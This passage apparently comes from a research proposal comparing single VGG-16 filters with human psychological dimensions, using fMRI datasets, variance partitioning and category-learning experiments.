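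Researchers estimate the upper limit by using ridge regression to fit a weighted sum of all the filters to each dimension on the first half, then scoring it on the second. Suppose the best single filter scores 0.55 for roundness, the best rotated axis averages 0.40 and the fitted direction scores 0.75. The filter's score is then (0.55 − 0.40)/(0.75 − 0.40), or 43%, of the way from the rotated-axis average to the fitted direction's score. This would suggest that the network's axes are partly aligned with roundness, but that most of the recoverable information about it lies in combinations of filters. The regression might miss the best direction because it has to fit 512 weights using only 360 objects, so the true upper limit could be higher.

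The last control uses another person's brain. For each voxel, researchers use half of the data to find the best-matching voxel in someone else, then score that pair on the other half. If two people's voxels correlate at only 0.3 after correction for noise, it would be unreasonable to reject a filter for falling short of 0.6. This control is easy to run in THINGS because all three people saw the same photographs. NSD has only 515 images that all eight people saw three times, although Chen and Bonner used 872 by including images that some people had seen less often.

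### Do the filter and the dimension explain the same response?

A filter and a human dimension might both predict a voxel for different reasons. Variance partitioning separates the part of the voxel's response that both explain from the parts that only one of them explains. It requires three regressions, one using the filter, one using the dimension and one using both. If R² is the share of variance that each regression explains,

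shared = R²(filter) + R²(dimension) − R²(both)

filter only = R²(both) − R²(dimension)

dimension only = R²(both) − R²(filter)

Suppose the animal dimension explains 36% of a voxel's response, and two filters each explain 25%. Filter A correlates with the animal dimension at 0.8 and filter B at 0.2.

| | Both together | Shared | Filter only | Dimension only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 36% | 25% | 0% | 11% |
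| Filter B | 51% | 10% | 15% | 26% |

Filters A and B would get the same ordinary encoding score. But the animal dimension explains everything that filter A explains about the voxel. Filter B mostly explains a part of the voxel's response that the dimension doesn't, perhaps the response to the green background in many photographs of animals. The single-filter view predicts results like those for filter A.

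Contier and colleagues used a slightly different calculation to compare dimensions with categories. To find what the dimensions alone explained, they first removed from both the dimensions and the brain responses everything the categories could predict, then fitted what was left. They tested the fit on scanning sessions held out from fitting. A test of filters should also use new types of object, for the same reason as the pairing step. Because there are thousands of voxels, researchers should use the first half to choose the voxels that the human dimension predicts best, and reserve the second half for the partitioning.

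### Correlated properties

A large shared portion still doesn't prove that the filter and the dimension are the same. Filter A could respond to fur, which correlates with being an animal and could explain the same part of the voxel's response. Researchers can test this by adding fur as another predictor and seeing how much of the shared portion remains. But this only works for properties someone has thought to measure, and when two properties nearly always occur together, a regression has little information to separate them.

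A better approach is to change the photographs. From the 26,107 in the full THINGS collection, researchers could select hairless animals, furry objects, and animals against plain or indoor backgrounds, so that fur and background no longer predict whether something is an animal. They would then check whether the filter already chosen still followed the human dimension. If the third view is correct, the match should be much worse on this set. If there are too few suitable photographs, designed images could fill the gaps.

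The same test should be run on the fitted direction, like the one suggested earlier for VGG-16's animal dimension. If the filter fails the test and the direction passes, the network represents the information, but not in a single filter.

### Thousands of filters and very few people

Comparing all 4,224 filters in VGG-16 with 66 dimensions gives 278,784 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, nearly 14,000 would look significant by chance. If researchers use the first half of the data to choose one filter per dimension, they need only 66 tests on the second half and can expect about three false positives. They can reduce these further by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those they report.

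Contier and colleagues did this at 1%, using 10,000 random shuffles of the test data to estimate what chance alone would produce. In the proposed test, each shuffle should move all the photographs of an object together. Twelve photographs of a giraffe are not independent evidence, so shuffling them separately would make chance matches look rarer than they are.

The number of people is harder to fix. Hebart and colleagues argue that with so many scans per person, each participant can count as a separate replication. This is a good argument that a result isn't a fluke of one brain, but it says less about how common the result is. If all three people in a random sample show an effect, the share of the population that has it could still be as low as 37%, using a 95% confidence limit. With eight out of eight, the limit rises to 69%, and with 30 out of 30, to 90%. (The eight people in NSD were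 not a random sample, because Allen and colleagues chose them for their data quality.)

Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made a different compromise in *A large-scale fMRI dataset for the visual processing of naturalistic scenes*, with 30 people and 57,120 images. A sensible plan would be to choose the filters using THINGS, then check a short list of them in a larger group like this one.

The people in the scanner should also make their own similarity judgements, because the 66 dimensions describe a group. A filter might match roundness as the average person judges it but not as a particular participant does.

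### Brain scans of people learning what to attend to

Every test so far could succeed without showing that people can attend to a dimension separately. Studies of category learning come closest to testing this. In these studies, a person learns by trial and error which objects belong together, and some features matter more than others.

*Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation* (Mack, Preston and Love, 2013) used simple figures that differed in size, shape, colour and position. Twenty people learned to sort nine of them into two categories before the scan. No single feature gave the right answer every time, so people could rely on different features. In the scanner they sorted the same nine figures and seven new ones, without being told whether they were right. The researchers fitted Nosofsky's model to each person's choices to estimate how much attention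 that person gave each feature. Similarities calculated with these attention weights matched patterns of activity in several brain areas, including lateral occipital cortex, which processes objects.

That comparison used whole patterns of similarity, so it did not show whether the brain's response to each feature had changed. Braunlich and Love (2018), in *Occipitotemporal Representations Reflect Individual Differences in Conceptual Knowledge*, reanalysed the scans by training a classifier to tell from activity in visual cortex whether, for example, a shape was red or green. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 91% of the time for position, 70% for size, 60% for shape and 54% for colour.

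The more weight a person gave a feature, the better the classifier could read it from that person's brain. Shifting all of someone's attention onto one feature would correspond to a gain of about 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 16), after adjusting for some features being easier to read than others. When Braunlich and Love randomly swapped the weights between people, the relationship was weaker in 99.4% of the shuffles. The brain responses therefore seem to reflect what each person had learned to use, not just which features were useful on average.

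They found similar results in data from a second experiment, which Mack and others had published in 2016. The analysis covered 21 people, who learned to sort pictures of insects that differed in their legs, antennae and mouthparts. One rule used a single feature, another combined two, and a third used all three. The attention weights came from SUSTAIN, a model that groups similar objects into clusters and learns which features matter. Again, the classifier identified heavily weighted features more accurately.

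The two results are consistent and come from different people and pictures, with the features assigned to the rules at random. But both effects were small, and the lower end of each confidence interval was close to zero. If the true effects are as large as estimated, a new study would need roughly 30 to 36 people for an 80% chance of detecting one. The experimenters also chose the features in advance, as in the monkey study of colour and motion, so the results don't show which dimensions people have for natural photographs. Braunlich and Love add that the effect might not appear for integral dimensions.

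### Attention weights on filters

Luo, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinating multiple mental faculties during learning*, have come closest to linking this kind of learning with filters. They gave each VGG-16 filter an attention weight, as in the 2020 study, and connected the network to a modified version of SUSTAIN. One part of the system learned the categories from the insect pictures, while the other adjusted the filter weights to supply the information required for this. A penalty pushed unnecessary weights to zero.

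The same rules were easy or hard for the system as for people. It switched off more filters when fewer features mattered, and its output became less precise for the irrelevant features. The scans showed a similar pattern. A classifier that used lateral occipital activity to tell insects apart made the most errors when one feature mattered and the fewest when all three did.

This makes attention weights on filters a more plausible model of what happens in visual cortex, but it doesn't show that single filters are the dimensions. The researchers had trained the network to produce three outputs, for legs, antennae and mouthparts, and each output was a weighted sum of all 100,352 numbers in the layer. The dimensions were therefore directions in the space of those numbers, even though attention acted on filters. The brain comparison also concerned the order of three tasks, which many other models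 could reproduce. When Luo, Mok and colleagues replaced VGG-16 with a transformer, the system learned in much the same way.

### Can one filter predict the effect of attention?

The proposed test would replace the insects with natural photographs and test a more specific prediction. Suppose that in the earlier steps, researchers found one filter that matches roundness and another that matches redness. They then choose objects that vary independently on the two dimensions and check with behavioural tests that people can attend to each dimension separately. People learn a rule based on roundness in one session and a rule based on redness in another, using the same photographs.

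The order of the tasks should vary between people, because the effects of learning may carry over from one task to the next. In *Category learning drives cortical attentional gain to diagnostic dimensions of perceptual information*, people learned categories of sounds, and their brains continued to respond differently along the dimension that distinguished the categories even when it no longer mattered.

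Let f(x) be the filters' responses to photograph x, and let w be a voxel's weights on the filters, estimated from scans before learning. Let v be the direction that attention stretches, scaled to have a length of 1. If attention multiplies responses along v by g, the voxel's response should change by

change(x) = (g − 1) × [v · f(x)] × [w · v]

For a single filter, v has a 1 for that filter and 0 for the others. If g is 1.4 and the voxel's weight on the filter is 0.5, a ball with a filter response of 2 should produce a change of 0.4 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.4. A box with a response of 0.5 should produce a change of 0.1.

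The same formula works for a fitted direction or a randomly rotated axis. Once v is fixed using human judgements of other photographs, g is the only number left to estimate for each version, so the comparison is fair. The most useful photographs are those where the filter and the fitted direction give different values for roundness.

Relying on w weakens the test, since different regression methods can give very different weights for the same voxel. It is safer to ignore w and test only whether the change is proportional to v · f(x) across photographs. Researchers would estimate the size of the effect in each voxel from half of the photographs and test that estimate on the other half.

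If all the round objects belong to category A, a voxel that seems to respond to roundness might be responding to the category instead. The two-feature rule from the insect experiment rules this out. Category A would contain objects that are both round and red, or neither, and category B would contain the rest. Both dimensions matter, but neither predicts the category on its own, so a stronger response to roundness can't be explained by a response to the category.

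A final rule, sorting objects by the sum of their roundness and redness, could test the axes themselves. If roundness and redness are people's real dimensions, attention can only increase the weight on each. Equal weights would stretch differences in the sum and in the contrast (roundness minus redness) by the same amount, even though the contrast is irrelevant to the rule. If the brain stretched only differences in the sum, roundness and redness would have no special status. Training would have to be short, since the face-blending experiments suggest that long practice can create new axes.

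### Outcomes and the views they support

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Single filters beat rotated axes, come close to fitted directions on new objects and share most of their explained voxel variance with the human dimension. Reweighting one filter predicts the effect of attention. | Single filters match psychological dimensions |
| Fitted directions work on new objects and on photographs that separate correlated properties, but single filters do no better than rotated axes. Reweighting the direction predicts the effect of attention better. | Dimensions are directions spread across filters |
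| Filters and fitted directions both work on ordinary photographs but fail when correlated properties are separated. | Networks rely on different image properties |
| Single filters win for some dimensions, such as redness, and fitted directions for others, such as being an animal. | A different answer for each kind of dimension |
| An untrained network does as well as a trained one. | None of the views, since the match doesn't depend on learned filters |
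| A filter matches people's judgements but shares little voxel variance with the dimension. | A match with behaviour, but not with that brain area |
| A filter matches a voxel in several people, but attention never stretches responses along it. | A visual axis that networks and brains share, with no evidence that it is a psychological dimension |
| Other people's voxels match no better than rotated axes do. | No conclusion, because the scans are too noisy or the voxels too mixed to test single axes |
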